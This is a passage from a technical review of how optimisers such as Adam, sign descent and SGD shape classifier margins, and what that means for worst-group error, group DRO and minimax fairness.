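where η is the learning rate and the division is separate for each weight. If the gradient changes slowly, m/√v is close to +1 or −1, and Adam behaves like sign descent, which moves every weight by the same amount and uses only the sign of its gradient.

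Zhang, Zou and Cao (2024), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data*, work out what this does to a linear classifier. They show that Adam on the full dataset tends to the largest value of

min over training points i of y_i(w·x_i) / max over features k of |w_k|

The denominator is the ℓ∞ norm, the size of the largest weight, instead of the Euclidean length of w. Besides separable data, the theorem requires a nonzero initial gradient for every weight and a v that averages over more past steps than m. The learning rate must fall to zero slowly enough for its sum to be infinite, and it must meet a further technical condition, which the usual polynomial schedules satisfy.

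Chaudhuri and colleagues' tail theorem holds for the Euclidean margin but does not carry over to the ℓ∞ margin. Suppose the core signal is split between two features, with offsets of 6 and 3, and the spurious feature is a third. Suppose also that all four groups have 10,000 points and the same spherical noise, so each is roughly a ball of radius 3.85. The Euclidean SVM weights the core features 2:1, which is also the robust optimum. Maximising the ℓ∞ margin requires equal weights, because raising the smaller weight to match the larger one does not increase the ℓ∞ norm of w in the denominator. The worst-group error is then about ten times the lowest possible, even though the groups are balanced.

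The weights needed to memorise individual examples are also smaller under the new norm. In Sagawa and colleagues' model with n examples and N noise features, a classifier can spread the memorised noise across so many features that the largest weight it needs shrinks roughly like √(n/N). They used Euclidean length to compare the weights needed to use the core and spurious features, so their conclusions do not automatically apply to Adam.

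Adam is not limited to gradient descent's logarithmic rate, because its steps do not shrink with the gradient. If the learning rate falls as t^(−a), Zhang and colleagues bound the shortfall in the ℓ∞ margin by terms of order t^(−a/2) for a below 2/3 and t^(−(1−a)) for a between 2/3 and 1. Near a = 2/3, halving the bound takes roughly eight times as many steps, whereas halving a logarithmic bound requires squaring the number of steps.

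The four-point example shows how much this matters for statistical skew. Under sign descent, both weights first grow at the same speed, which gives a tilt of 45 degrees when B = 1. Once v reaches ½·ln(p/(1 − p)), it hovers there while u keeps growing by η at every step. For p = 90% and η = 0.01, the tilt falls to 4.7 degrees after about 1,330 steps, whereas gradient descent with a learning rate of 1 takes a million steps to reach the same tilt. Sign descent relies more on the spurious feature than gradient descent does at the start, but much less soon afterwards.

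### Small batches and learning-rate schedules

In practice Adam estimates each step from a small batch of examples, which can change the margin again. *Implicit Bias of Per-Sample Adam on Separable Data* (Baek, Song and Yun, 2025) studies the case where the optimiser uses one example per step, in a fixed order. The running average v then adds up the squares of individual examples' gradients instead of squaring their sum. The two can differ greatly when gradients of different examples partly cancel.

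Their clearest result, Theorem 3.3, concerns data in which all the features of an example have the same absolute value, such as (2, 2, 2, −2). Adam's division by √v then rescales every weight by nearly the same factor, so it no longer gives some features an advantage over others. Per-sample Adam converges to the direction of the Euclidean SVM if the loss tends to zero and the learning rate falls as t^(−a), where 2/3 < a ≤ 1. On the same data, full-batch Adam maximises the ℓ∞ margin.

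For other data, Baek and colleagues analyse a simplified algorithm that approximates per-sample Adam when v has a very long memory. Assuming that its direction converges and that the support vectors are linearly independent, they show that it minimises a weighted length

Σ_k M_k·w_k² subject to y_i(w·x_i) ≥ 1 for every training point i

where M_k = √(Σ_i c_i²·x_ik²) and c_i is the share of example i in the solution. The shares depend on the solution and the solution depends on the shares, so one has to find a pair that is consistent. With ten random points in 50 dimensions, the result matched neither standard margin, though it was closer to the Euclidean one. On another small dataset it matched the ℓ∞ margin.

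The weights M_k penalise features with large values. In Puli and colleagues' model, the spurious feature is B times as large as the core feature, so under the Euclidean norm it needs only 1/B² as much squared length to reach the same margin. Under the weighted length it would need 1/B as much, which for B = 10 is a tenth instead of a hundredth. The spurious feature would still have an advantage, but less memorised noise would be enough to cancel it.

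The schedule of learning rates matters too. Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *Watch Your Step*, study full-batch Adam with a learning rate proportional to t^α on models in which multiplying all parameters by z multiplies the output by z^L. For a linear classifier L is 1, and for a ReLU network without intercepts it is the number of layers. They find three regimes:

| Learning rate t^α | Limit of training | Linear classifier | Three-layer network |
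|---|---|---|---|
| α < 1/L − 1 | ℓ∞ margin | α < 0 | α < −0.67 |
| α from 1/L − 1 to 1/L − ½ | ℓ∞ margin, if the gradient's direction converges and has no zero entries | 0 to 0.5 | −0.67 to −0.17 |
| α > 1/L − ½ | A weighted Euclidean margin that depends on the run | α > 0.5 | α > −0.17 |

A constant learning rate corresponds to α = 0, so a linear classifier still converges to the maximum ℓ∞ margin under the stated condition. For networks with three or more layers, a constant rate falls in the last regime, where gradients shrink faster than the weight Adam gives to past gradients. Large early gradients therefore permanently fix the relative sizes of the entries of v, and two runs that differ only in their starting point can maximise differently weighted margins. Gronich and Vardi prove that for deep linear networks no single convex measure of size, including any squared norm, describes the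 limits of all runs in this regime. As with the other results for nonlinear models, the limit satisfies only the first-order conditions for a maximum.

They also trained three-layer networks on 1,024 images to classify digits as even or odd. The fastest-decaying learning rate gave the largest ℓ∞ margin and the nearly constant rates gave the smallest, as expected from the theory.

All these theorems leave out the small constant, typically 10⁻⁸, that software adds to Adam's denominator to avoid division by zero. If training runs long enough, this constant dominates v, and earlier work found that Adam then tends to the Euclidean margin. Zhang and colleagues argue that training seldom lasts that long. In a test with the constant included, Gronich and Vardi saw the Euclidean margin rise late in training, but the order of the ℓ∞ margins under the schedules stayed the same to the end.

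### Minority accuracy under different optimisers

Experiments on minority groups mostly favour Adam over stochastic gradient descent (SGD), but the reasons may have little to do with the final margin. *The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compares the two on tasks with a simple spurious feature. In one task, the model had to distinguish images of the digit 0, which had a red patch in the corner, from images of 1 and 2, which had a green patch. The colours were swapped at test time. Another task used the Dominoes dataset, which puts a digit above a photograph of a car or truck. The vehicle determines the label, and the digit agrees with it in 95% of cases.

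In *On the Comparison of Optimizers for Imbalanced Learning*, Lezane, Bachoc and colleagues (2026) studied minorities without a designated spurious feature. On the Covertype data, they trained classifiers to tell one type of forest from all others. Aspen forest, 1.6% of the data, was a hidden minority within the larger class. In CIFAR-10, they made cars rare. They used AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay.

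| Task and measure | SGD | Adam or AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, accuracy with colours swapped | 66.6% | 86% |
| Dominoes, worst-group accuracy | 0.8% | 14.2% |
| Dominoes, worst group after balanced last-layer retraining | 71.0% | 84.7% |
| Covertype, accuracy on aspen | 51.4% | 63.9% |
| Covertype, accuracy on the majority | 88.3% | 91.0% |
| CIFAR-10, accuracy on cars, average of iterations 1–30 | 86.0% | 91.8% |
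| CIFAR-10, accuracy on other classes, same average | 92.9% | 95.5% |

The Dominoes results suggest that much of Adam's advantage comes from the features the network learns. Before retraining, both networks failed on most examples in their worst group. Retraining only the last layer on balanced data helped both networks a great deal, and the one trained with Adam stayed almost 14 points ahead. Vasudeva and colleagues also report that Adam had better worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments.

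Their theory gives a reason for the difference in features. On data from three Gaussian clusters, a two-layer network trained by gradient descent learns a straight boundary that uses one feature, while sign descent learns a bent boundary that uses two. The proof assumes unlimited data and a loss that is linear in the score. Under that loss, every example has the same weight in the gradient throughout training, as it does at the start of ordinary training. The proof therefore has no bearing on whether a larger ℓ∞ margin protects minorities.

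Slow training on the minority is another explanation. In *When majority rules, minority loses*, Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025) measured how much longer training takes to fit a minority than to reach the same accuracy overall. They cut one CIFAR-10 class to a fraction of its original size and recorded when training accuracy reached 90%, first over all examples and then on the rare class. The delay between the two, as a percentage of the time to reach 90% overall, was zero when the class kept 80% of its images. When it kept 1%, the delay ranged from 145% for ResNet101, a large network, to 450% for MobileNetV2, a small one. In other datasets, the delay was 416% for high-income women in census data and 45% for bluish satellite images, though each group made up about 3% of its dataset. Preliminary runs with AdamW showed a similar relative delay.

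Their theorem compares training on all the data with training on the majority alone. If the minority contributes little to the gradient and curvature of the loss, each solution of one problem lies close to a solution of the other. In an experiment with a 3% minority, the two solutions for a ResNet18 differed by only 0.6% of the length of the parameter vector, but gradient descent took 469 passes through the data to get from one to the other because gradients near the majority-only solution are tiny.

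This theory assumes that the loss has minima at finite parameter values. Logistic loss on separable data has none, so the theory applies to regularised or non-separable problems and does not cover convergence to the SVM. Most of the measurements are also of training accuracy, and Sagawa and colleagues showed on Waterbirds that a network can fit a minority's training images and still fail on new ones.

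Lezane and colleagues use related reasoning to compare optimisers. They consider every minority whose gradient has length at most ψ(‖θ‖ + D), where θ contains the parameters, D is a constant and ψ measures how much influence the minority can have. As long as the total gradient is longer than this limit, gradient descent cannot increase the majority's loss for any such minority. They then bound the time until this condition fails.

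For gradient descent, the loss falls at a rate equal to the squared length of the gradient. Inside the region that rate is at least ψ²D², and the total fall cannot exceed the initial loss minus its minimum, so

time in the region ≤ (initial loss − minimum loss) / (ψ²D²)

Sign descent moves at a fixed speed, so its loss falls at a rate proportional to the gradient's size rather than the square of that size. Its bound therefore grows only like 1/ψ. Making the minority's influence ten times smaller multiplies the bound by 100 for gradient descent but only by 10 for sign descent.

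Lezane and colleagues note that these upper limits do not prove that sign descent leaves the region earlier on any given problem. Leaving the region also means only that training could favour some possible minority, which need not be the one of interest. In their linear regression tests, the ratio of gradient descent's time to sign descent's grew like ψ^(−0.90) on one dataset, close to the ψ^(−1) that the bounds suggest, but only like ψ^(−0.37) on the other.

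The CIFAR-10 comparison is also about speed, since accuracy on both cars and other classes reached 99% after about 40 iterations. The contrast was larger in a language modelling test with a small GPT-2 model. Loss on the rarest 5% of tokens rose and then fell under AdamW, but under SGD it rose throughout the experiment while loss on common tokens fell.

### A network that learns the shortcut first

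With a nonlinear network, early training can ignore the core feature almost completely. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, prove this for a task in which the core feature is harder to learn than the spurious one. Each input has d coordinates, all +1 or −1. The label is

y = −x₁x₂

so it is +1 when the first two coordinates differ, the rule known as exclusive-or (XOR). The third coordinate is the spurious feature, which equals the label with probability 1 − λ. The minority therefore makes up a share λ of the data, and the other d − 3 coordinates are noise. No linear classifier can compute XOR, but a linear classifier that reads x₃ is right on the whole majority.

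The model is a two-layer network with ReLU units, each of which outputs a·max(0, w·x), and the network's output is the average over units. SGD trains both layers on the logistic loss and draws a fresh batch at every step. An ideal network of just four units computes

f*(x) = ½(|x₁ − x₂| − |x₁ + x₂|)

which equals the label on every input.

This ideal network, f*, also has the largest possible margin for its size, if we define size as the average of |a|·‖w‖ over the units. If every combination of coordinates is equally likely, a unit of size one adds at most √2/4 to the average of y·f(x). It adds that much only if w points along x₁ − x₂ or x₁ + x₂, with no weight on x₃ or the noise. The margin is the smallest value of y·f(x), which cannot exceed the average, so the margin of a network of size one is at most √2/4. The network f* has the same value of y·f(x) everywhere and, rescaled to size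 one, reaches this limit. In this task, then, a maximum-margin network makes no errors on either group.

SGD goes elsewhere, at least for a long time. Theorem 3.2 of LaBonte and Muthukumar assumes a small starting scale, large batches, a suitable learning rate η and a minority share λ far below 1/log d. After about log(d)/η steps, with probability at least 1 − d^(−C) for a large constant C,

majority accuracy ≥ 1 − d^(−C) and minority accuracy ≤ d^(−C)

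Without the spurious feature, a similar network would have learned XOR in that number of steps. The proof divides training into phases:

- **Phase Ia** lasts about √(log d / d)/η steps. In every unit, the weight on x₃ takes the same sign as the output weight a, so the unit now votes for the label that x₃ suggests.
- **Phase Ib** lasts about log log(d)/η steps. The weight on x₃ grows exponentially. The XOR weights can grow at a similar relative rate, but the push that starts their growth is smaller by a factor of about √d. By the end, the network predicts x₃ on nearly all inputs.
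- **Phase II** takes up most of the training. Majority examples have high scores and therefore small gradients, which slows the growth of the spurious weight. It also suppresses the XOR weights, whose updates shrink exponentially with the average spurious score.

In Phase II, the majority examples no longer provide much gradient for learning XOR. The minority examples have large losses, but there are too few of them to change the outcome in the time available.

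This result would also be a problem for last-layer retraining, which relies on the network having learned the core feature. By the end of the period the theorem covers, the XOR weights have grown by only a polylogarithmic factor from their tiny starting values, which leaves little for a new last layer to recover.

The restriction on λ is essential to the proof. The average spurious score γ stops growing when

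γ = ln((1 − λ)/λ)

which is the log-odds that x₃ agrees with the label. The same log-odds set the spurious weight in the four-point example. If λ shrinks fast enough as d grows, γ stays below this level throughout the period. With a fixed λ, training reaches the level, the spurious weight stops growing or declines, and XOR can catch up. A 5% minority, as in Waterbirds, is not obviously small enough: for d = 2,048, 1/log d is about 13%.

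In simulations with 100 coordinates, LaBonte and Muthukumar found that SGD learned XOR when the minority share was large enough. Some units learned it around step 500, while others kept the spurious feature, and the network eventually classified both groups perfectly. Retraining the last layer could favour the units that compute XOR, so it is much more likely to help here than in the extreme case.

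For fixed λ they have a theory only of a simplified model with one unit. Once the spurious weight has settled, the XOR weight s grows at the rate

R = 2λ(1 − λ)·ln((1 − λ)/λ)

and overtakes the spurious weight after a time of about ln(√γ/s₀)/R, where s₀ is its starting value. If s₀ is 0.001, cutting the minority from 10% to 1% of the data makes this take 4.6 times as long, and cutting it to 0.1% makes it take about 31 times as long.

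## What the link offers to minimax views of fairness

When the groups are groups of people, a low worst-group error is a standard of fairness as well as of robustness. Diana, Gill and colleagues (2021), in *Minimax Group Fairness*, call a model minimax fair if no other model in its class has a lower error on its worst-off group:

minimise over models h: max over groups g of error_g(h)

A more common standard requires equal error rates. Suppose a model misclassifies 20% of group A and 5% of group B, and no other model does better on A. The model is minimax fair, but equalising the error rates would mean raising B's to 20% without helping A.

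The same holds in general. If a model has the same error e in every group, its worst-group error is e. The minimax model's worst-group error is then at most e, so no group has a higher error under it. People may still prefer equality if a difference in error between groups is itself harmful, for instance because two groups compete for the same loans.

Minimax fairness also has a weakness, because it depends only on the highest group error. In the example, a model with errors of 20% and 19% is also minimax fair. Diana and colleagues therefore consider a second problem, which minimises average error while keeping every group's error below a chosen limit.

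They solve the minimax problem as a game between a learner and a regulator. In each round, the learner finds the model with the lowest weighted sum of group errors. The regulator then multiplies each group's weight by exp(η·error), so groups with high errors count for more in the next round. With K groups, a model drawn at random from the first ln K/(2ε²) rounds has an expected worst-group error within ε of the optimum. That is about 6,900 rounds for four groups and ε = 0.01. The guarantee assumes that the learner can solve each weighted problem exactly, which is realistic for least squares but not for minimising the number of classification errors.

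If the model class can fit all the training data, this game has no unique answer. Every interpolating classifier has zero training error in every group, so the regulator's weights stop changing. Implicit bias then determines which of these classifiers training produces, and so how well it performs on new data from each group. Standard learning theory is little help in predicting that performance. Diana and colleagues bound the gap between training and population error by a quantity of order √(d·ln n/n), where n is the size of the smallest group and d measures the complexity of the model class. For a linear classifier on 2,048 features and the 56 waterbirds on land in Waterbirds, that quantity is about 12, far above the maximum possible error rate of 1.

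### The SVM as robust optimisation

The maximum-margin classifier (SVM) has a worst-case guarantee that does not mention groups. Suppose an adversary may move every training point by up to a distance ε. Moving x by δ changes its score by y(w·δ), and the largest possible drop is ε‖w‖, which occurs when δ points straight at the boundary. All points therefore stay on the correct side if and only if

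y_i(w·x_i + b) > ε‖w‖ for every training point i

Dividing by ‖w‖ shows that every point must be further than ε from the boundary. A classifier's margin is therefore the limit on how far points can move without being misclassified, and the SVM has the largest margin of any linear classifier.

Faghri, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias*, use a version of this result for any way of measuring the size of δ. If ‖·‖ is the chosen norm, the largest drop in score is ε‖w‖_*, where the dual norm ‖w‖_* is the largest value of w·δ over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ 1. The most robust classifier is then the solution of

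minimise ‖w‖_* subject to y_i(w·x_i + b) ≥ 1 for every training point i

On separable data, different training algorithms minimise different norms of w, so they protect against different perturbations:

| Training algorithm | Norm of w that it minimises | Perturbations that it withstands best |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | Euclidean length | Those with a small Euclidean length |
| Sign descent | Size of the largest weight | Those with a small total change over all features |
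| Coordinate descent, which changes one weight per step | Sum of the absolute weights | Those with a small change in each feature |

Full-batch Adam also maximises the ℓ∞ margin under the conditions described earlier, so it can be grouped with sign descent. A mismatch between algorithm and perturbation can harm robustness. *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues, 2024) bounds the error of linear classifiers when an adversary can change each feature slightly. If only k of d features matter and the inputs are equally sparse, the adversary's contribution to the bound is √(d/k) times as large when the weights are measured by their Euclidean norm as when they are measured by the sum of their absolute values. For k = 4 and d = 10,000, it is 50 times as large.

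We can also describe the SVM's guarantee in terms of groups. *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* (Shen, Lin and Wang, 2026) uses an adversary who chooses the mix of groups and moves the examples in each group g by up to a radius ε_g. If the radius is the same for all groups, the SVM keeps the worst-group error at zero up to a larger radius than any other linear classifier, and we can train it without group labels.

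But new members of a group are not small perturbations of its training examples. In the disc example with groups of 10,000 and 100, the SVM withstands larger movements of the training examples than the invariant classifier does, but has a much higher worst-group error.

Unequal radii could correct this. In the disc model, giving a group a radius of ε_g has the same effect as adding ε_g to its reach. If the minority's radius exceeds the majority's by the difference in reach, here 1.34, the discs become equally large and the most robust classifier is the invariant one. Unlike the margin ratio of 1.62, this difference can be chosen without knowing the core offset. The effect also lasts throughout training, unlike that of a fixed weight, because the adversary lowers a score by ε_g‖w‖, which grows with ‖w‖.

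### When group DRO has the same limit as ERM

Group DRO is a game much like that of Diana and colleagues. The learner minimises, and the adversary maximises,

Σ_g q_g · (average training loss of group g)

where the group weights q_g are non-negative and add up to one. In each round, the adversary multiplies q_g by exp(ν·loss of group g) and rescales the weights, and the learner takes a gradient step. There are two main differences from the earlier game: the adversary responds to losses instead of errors, and the user keeps the last model instead of drawing one at random.

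Zhai and colleagues give conditions under which changing weights like these have no effect on the limit of a linear classifier. The training inputs must be linearly independent, which is possible only if there are at least as many features as examples. If, in addition,

- no example's weight approaches zero,
- the training loss tends to zero, and
- the direction of w converges,

then the limit is the SVM. If the weights themselves converge to positive values, the last two conditions follow for a small enough learning rate. Zhai and colleagues do not prove that group DRO's weights converge in this way. They checked it on six images of handwritten digits, using the squared loss.

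A rough calculation for the logistic loss suggests that each group's weight settles at the group's share of the support vector coefficients in the SVM solution. Late in training, w grows in the SVM's direction, which is a combination of support vectors, so each group's total pull on w must match its share. This pull is proportional to the group's weight times its loss. If a group's weight is below its share, its loss must be higher than the other groups' losses, and the adversary raises its weight. When the weights equal the shares, all the losses are equal and the weights stop changing. A group without support vectors has a share of zero, so its weight tends to zero and violates the first condition, but removing such a group would not move the SVM boundary.

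In the disc example, the majority groups would end up with 73% of the weight and the minority groups with 27%, although the minority's error rate is far higher. The adversary responds only to training losses, which depend on the few training points nearest the boundary.

This explains why early work on group DRO needed strong regularisation. A network that fits every group's training images almost perfectly leaves very little loss for the adversary to reweight. Zhai and colleagues note that, without regularisation, group DRO's test performance eventually fell to ERM's level. A large L2 penalty prevents this by stopping the network from fitting the training data perfectly.

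A small penalty is not enough. For very wide networks, Zhai and colleagues show that if the training loss stays below ε, the regularised network makes the same prediction as a particular maximum-margin classifier wherever that classifier's score exceeds a threshold proportional to

1/√(−ln 2ε)

Reducing the loss from 0.01 to 0.000001 lowers the threshold by less than half, so moderate regularisation could still change the predictions for borderline examples. Group DRO with strong regularisation does not reach the SVM limit, so its success is not evidence that the SVM is fair.

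### Letting the adversary change the margins

*Achieving Group Distributional Robustness and Minimax Group Fairness with Interpolating Classifiers* (Martinez Gil, Bertran and Sapiro, 2024) proposes bi-level group DRO, which changes both the learner's and the adversary's side of the minimax game. The adversary responds to the groups' error rates on held-out data, which can still differ after the network has fitted every training example.

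The learner uses a tempered loss, which leaves an example's score s unchanged while the example is on the wrong side of the boundary. Once it is on the correct side and its score grows, the loss gradually replaces s with s/q_g. For a linear classifier on separable data, gradient descent then converges to the direction of the solution of

minimise ‖w‖² subject to y_i(w·x_i) ≥ q_g for every training point i in group g

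A group with a larger weight therefore gets a larger margin. This is the group-sensitive SVM of Kini and colleagues, except that the adversary sets the margins during training. In the disc example, the invariant classifier would require about 62% of the weight on the minority groups. All groups would have the same population error under that classifier, so an adversary that responded to population errors would gain nothing by changing the weights.

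The table shows worst-group error in per cent. Adult contains census records, HAM10K contains images of skin lesions, and German Credit contains loan applicants.

| Method | Waterbirds | CIFAR-10 | Adult | HAM10K | German Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 33.8 | 29.0 | 44.1 | 16.1 | 100.0 |
| Group DRO | 33.2 | 25.5 | 24.6 | 9.0 | 83.3 |
| Bi-level group DRO, ordinary loss | 16.5 | 21.8 | 23.6 | 7.3 | 68.3 |
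| Bi-level group DRO, tempered loss | 10.1 | 21.9 | 22.8 | 7.1 | 63.8 |

On Waterbirds, group DRO was hardly better than ERM, as one would expect if both converge to the same classifier. Using held-out errors halved the worst-group error there and helped on every other dataset. The tempered loss gave a further clear gain only on Waterbirds. The German Credit figures vary by more than 20 points between data splits, so they are weak evidence of differences between methods.

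The held-out adversary helps with the ordinary loss, even though weights are supposed to have no effect on the limiting classifier. If one group's held-out error stays 10 points higher than another's, the logarithm of the ratio of their weights grows in proportion to the number of rounds, while ‖w‖ grows only logarithmically under gradient descent. The better-off group's weight then tends to zero, a case that the theorem of Zhai and colleagues excludes by assumption.

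Martinez Gil and colleagues also tried to balance the two goals by minimising 10% of the average error plus 90% of the worst-group error. On Waterbirds, the tempered method scored 18.8% on this measure. The model trained only for the worst group would have scored at most 10.1%, because average error cannot exceed worst-group error. So training for the mixed goal missed a better model that the same method could reach. Part of the reason may be that they set a minimum weight for every group when training for the mixed goal, which prevents the weights from tending to zero.

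Their theory also leaves much to be settled empirically. Even if the adversary received fresh held-out examples in every round, the bound would allow a gap of about 13 percentage points between held-out and population error for a smallest group of 133, at 95% confidence. The convergence guarantee assumes much of what one would want to prove, namely that a model trained on the weighted training data comes within a constant factor of the lowest possible held-out error.

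Shen and colleagues use validation data to learn the radii ε_g and a limit on how unequal the group weights can become. They tested the method on versions of standard datasets in which the minority group itself changes. In CelebA, for example, the blond men in the training and validation sets had no glasses and those in the test set all wore them. Worst-group accuracy was:

| Method | Coloured digits | CelebA | CivilComments |
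|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 71.3% | 59.2% | 34.8% |
| Learned weight limit, no perturbations | 73.9% | 77.0% | 57.9% |
| Learned weight limit, one learned radius | 74.0% | 81.8% | 59.5% |
| Learned weight limit, one learned radius per group | 74.2% | 82.8% | 57.4% |

Most of the gain again comes from using held-out data. Perturbations add about five points on CelebA and little elsewhere, and separate radii are not clearly better than a common one. With three runs per method and standard deviations of up to five points, the experiment could easily miss a modest benefit from unequal radii.

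### A coincidence that does not depend on margins

ERM can also be minimax fair for a reason unrelated to geometry. Singh, Kleindessner and colleagues (2023), in *When do Minimax-fair Learning and Empirical Risk Minimization Coincide?*, prove that it is if two conditions hold:

- **Recoverable groups.** For each group, some function in the model class returns 1 for the group's members and 0 for everyone else.
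- **An expressive class.** If f, g and h are in the class, so is h(x)·f(x) + (1 − h(x))·g(x). With a group indicator as h, this model uses f for the group's members and g for everyone else.

To prove this, suppose ERM's model f is not the best possible for some group, and let f* be a model with lower loss on that group. The two conditions guarantee that the class also contains a combined model that uses f* for that group's members and f for everyone else. This model has a lower loss on the group and the same loss on all other examples, so its average loss is lower than f's, which contradicts the definition of ERM. ERM is therefore optimal for every group, however small, and no model can have a lower worst-group loss.

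Large decision trees and neural networks approximately satisfy the second condition, but a linear classifier does not, because switching between two linear rules is not a linear rule. The two coincidences therefore apply to different situations:

| | Maximum-margin link | Result of Singh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model class | Linear classifiers | Classes that can use a different rule for each group |
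| Condition on the data | Separable groups with nearly equal reach and the same spherical noise | Features that identify the group |
| Use of a spurious feature | None in the limit | Allowed wherever it lowers a group's loss |
| What coincides | The SVM and the best linear classifier for the population, in the limit | ERM and the minimax model on the training set |

The difference matters most when groups depend on the label, as they do in Waterbirds. Assigning a picture to the group "waterbirds on land" requires its label. Defining groups by background alone satisfies the first condition, since the background is visible. But 98.4% of the training birds on land are landbirds, so protecting birds on land as a group does little for the waterbirds among them. A model that classifies every bird on land as a landbird has only 1.6% error in that group.

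Singh and colleagues also prove a version for groups that the features do not identify. ERM is at least as good as the minimax model if it makes the best possible prediction for every input and if group membership adds no information about the label beyond what the features provide. Groups defined by the label fail this condition too, unless the features determine the label.

They tested the theory on 36 combinations of tabular data and groups, such as income data grouped by sex or race. They used five types of model and included the group as a feature, so the first condition held by design. For every type of model, ERM's worst-group accuracy on test data was on average less than one percentage point below that of minimax training.

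This is useful practical evidence for trying ERM first, but weaker evidence for the theorem. Logistic regression and linear support vector classifiers also passed, even though they do not satisfy the second condition. Some of the minimax networks had much lower worst-group accuracy than ERM even on the training data, probably because the minimax algorithm had not converged. The statistical tests treat all 36 combinations as independent, but 24 of them come from the same US census survey.

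### Protection without group labels

When the conditions for the maximum-margin link hold, training by gradient descent protects the worst group without records of group membership for either the training data or a held-out set, which the other methods in this section cannot do. It does so for every grouping that meets the conditions. Diana and colleagues point out that using protected attributes as inputs can be illegal in areas such as credit and insurance. Their own method does not use them as inputs but still needs them during training.

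However, a developer needs group labels to check whether the conditions hold, because reach and the direction of the spurious feature are both properties of a group. Without labels, the developer would have to rely on evidence from similar data or on knowledge of how the data arose. The protection would also depend on the optimiser and on how long training lasts.

The link also does not guarantee equal error rates. In the four-group model, the invariant classifier has the same error in every group, but only because the noise is the same in all of them.

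Label errors are a further problem. In low dimensions, one mislabelled example deep inside the other class makes the data inseparable, so the hard-margin SVM no longer exists. With enough features it exists, but it has to fit the wrong label. If label errors are more common in one group, the resulting harm may be unequal. The same problem arises even with perfect labels when the classes overlap, as they do in most data about people. Two applicants with identical recorded features may differ in whether they repay a loan, and no classifier can get both right.

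### Whether worst-group error is the right target

Groups can also differ in how predictable they are. If one group's outcomes are hard to predict whatever the model, that group has the highest error under every reasonable model, so minimising worst-group error means optimising for that group alone. *Towards Fair Predictions* (2026), which concerns predictions of when events such as deaths will occur, raises the related objection that maximising the lowest performance can miss models that are much better overall and only slightly worse in the worst case.

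Han, Banerjee and Sun (2026), in *Maximin Relative Improvement*, propose measuring how much of the possible improvement each group receives. Let R_g(f) be the loss of model f on group g, f₀ a simple baseline such as predicting the average, and f*_g the best model for that group alone. The relative improvement is

ρ_g(f) = [R_g(f₀) − R_g(f)] / [R_g(f₀) − R_g(f*_g)]

For a group g, ρ_g is 0 when a model is no better than the baseline and 1 when it is as good as the group's best model. Han and colleagues choose the model that maximizes the smallest ρ_g. They show that this corresponds to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution from bargaining theory, in which parties who must share one outcome receive equal fractions of their best possible gains. If the baseline is in the model class, no group is worse off than under the baseline.

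In the main example, a model predicts income from age in North Dakota. Age can reduce the prediction loss about ten times as much for non-white workers as for white workers. One existing criterion, minimax regret, minimises the largest gap between a group's loss and the lowest loss possible for that group. It gave a relative improvement of 82% for non-white workers and −74% for white workers, who did worse than the baseline. Maximising the smallest relative improvement gave both groups 57%.

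Such differences were common in the census data. Han and colleagues compared two groups at a time in all 50 states, using one of four features to predict income. In 73% of the 400 cases, one group's possible improvement was more than 1.25 times the other's. Models with many features might show smaller differences.

Relative improvement has the opposite weakness, because it can give a tiny possible gain as much importance as a large one. Suppose the baseline misclassifies 50% of group A and 22% of group B, and the lowest possible errors are 10% and 20%. Compare two models:

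| | Error in A | Error in B | Relative improvement in A | Relative improvement in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 12% | 21.5% | 95% | 25% |
| Model 2 | 30% | 21% | 50% | 50% |

The second model misclassifies another 18% of A to reduce the error in B by half a percentage point. It scores better on relative improvement, but the first model scores better on worst-group error. Han and colleagues suggest choosing a criterion by the properties that matter in each application, and do not claim that theirs is always better.

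In the four-group model, the choice makes less difference. Each group contains only one label, so always predicting that label is perfect for the group. If the baseline is random guessing, every group can gain the same amount, and relative improvement ranks classifiers the same way worst-group error does. The invariant classifier is best by both criteria. Han and colleagues suggest a majority-class baseline for classification, but that baseline is already perfect for every group with the majority label, so relative improvement is undefined for those groups.

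Han and colleagues leave open the case of models with more parameters than training examples. If we measure relative improvement by training error, every interpolating classifier gives every group 100% of its possible gain, so this criterion also doesn't distinguish among them, and the training algorithm determines which one we get.
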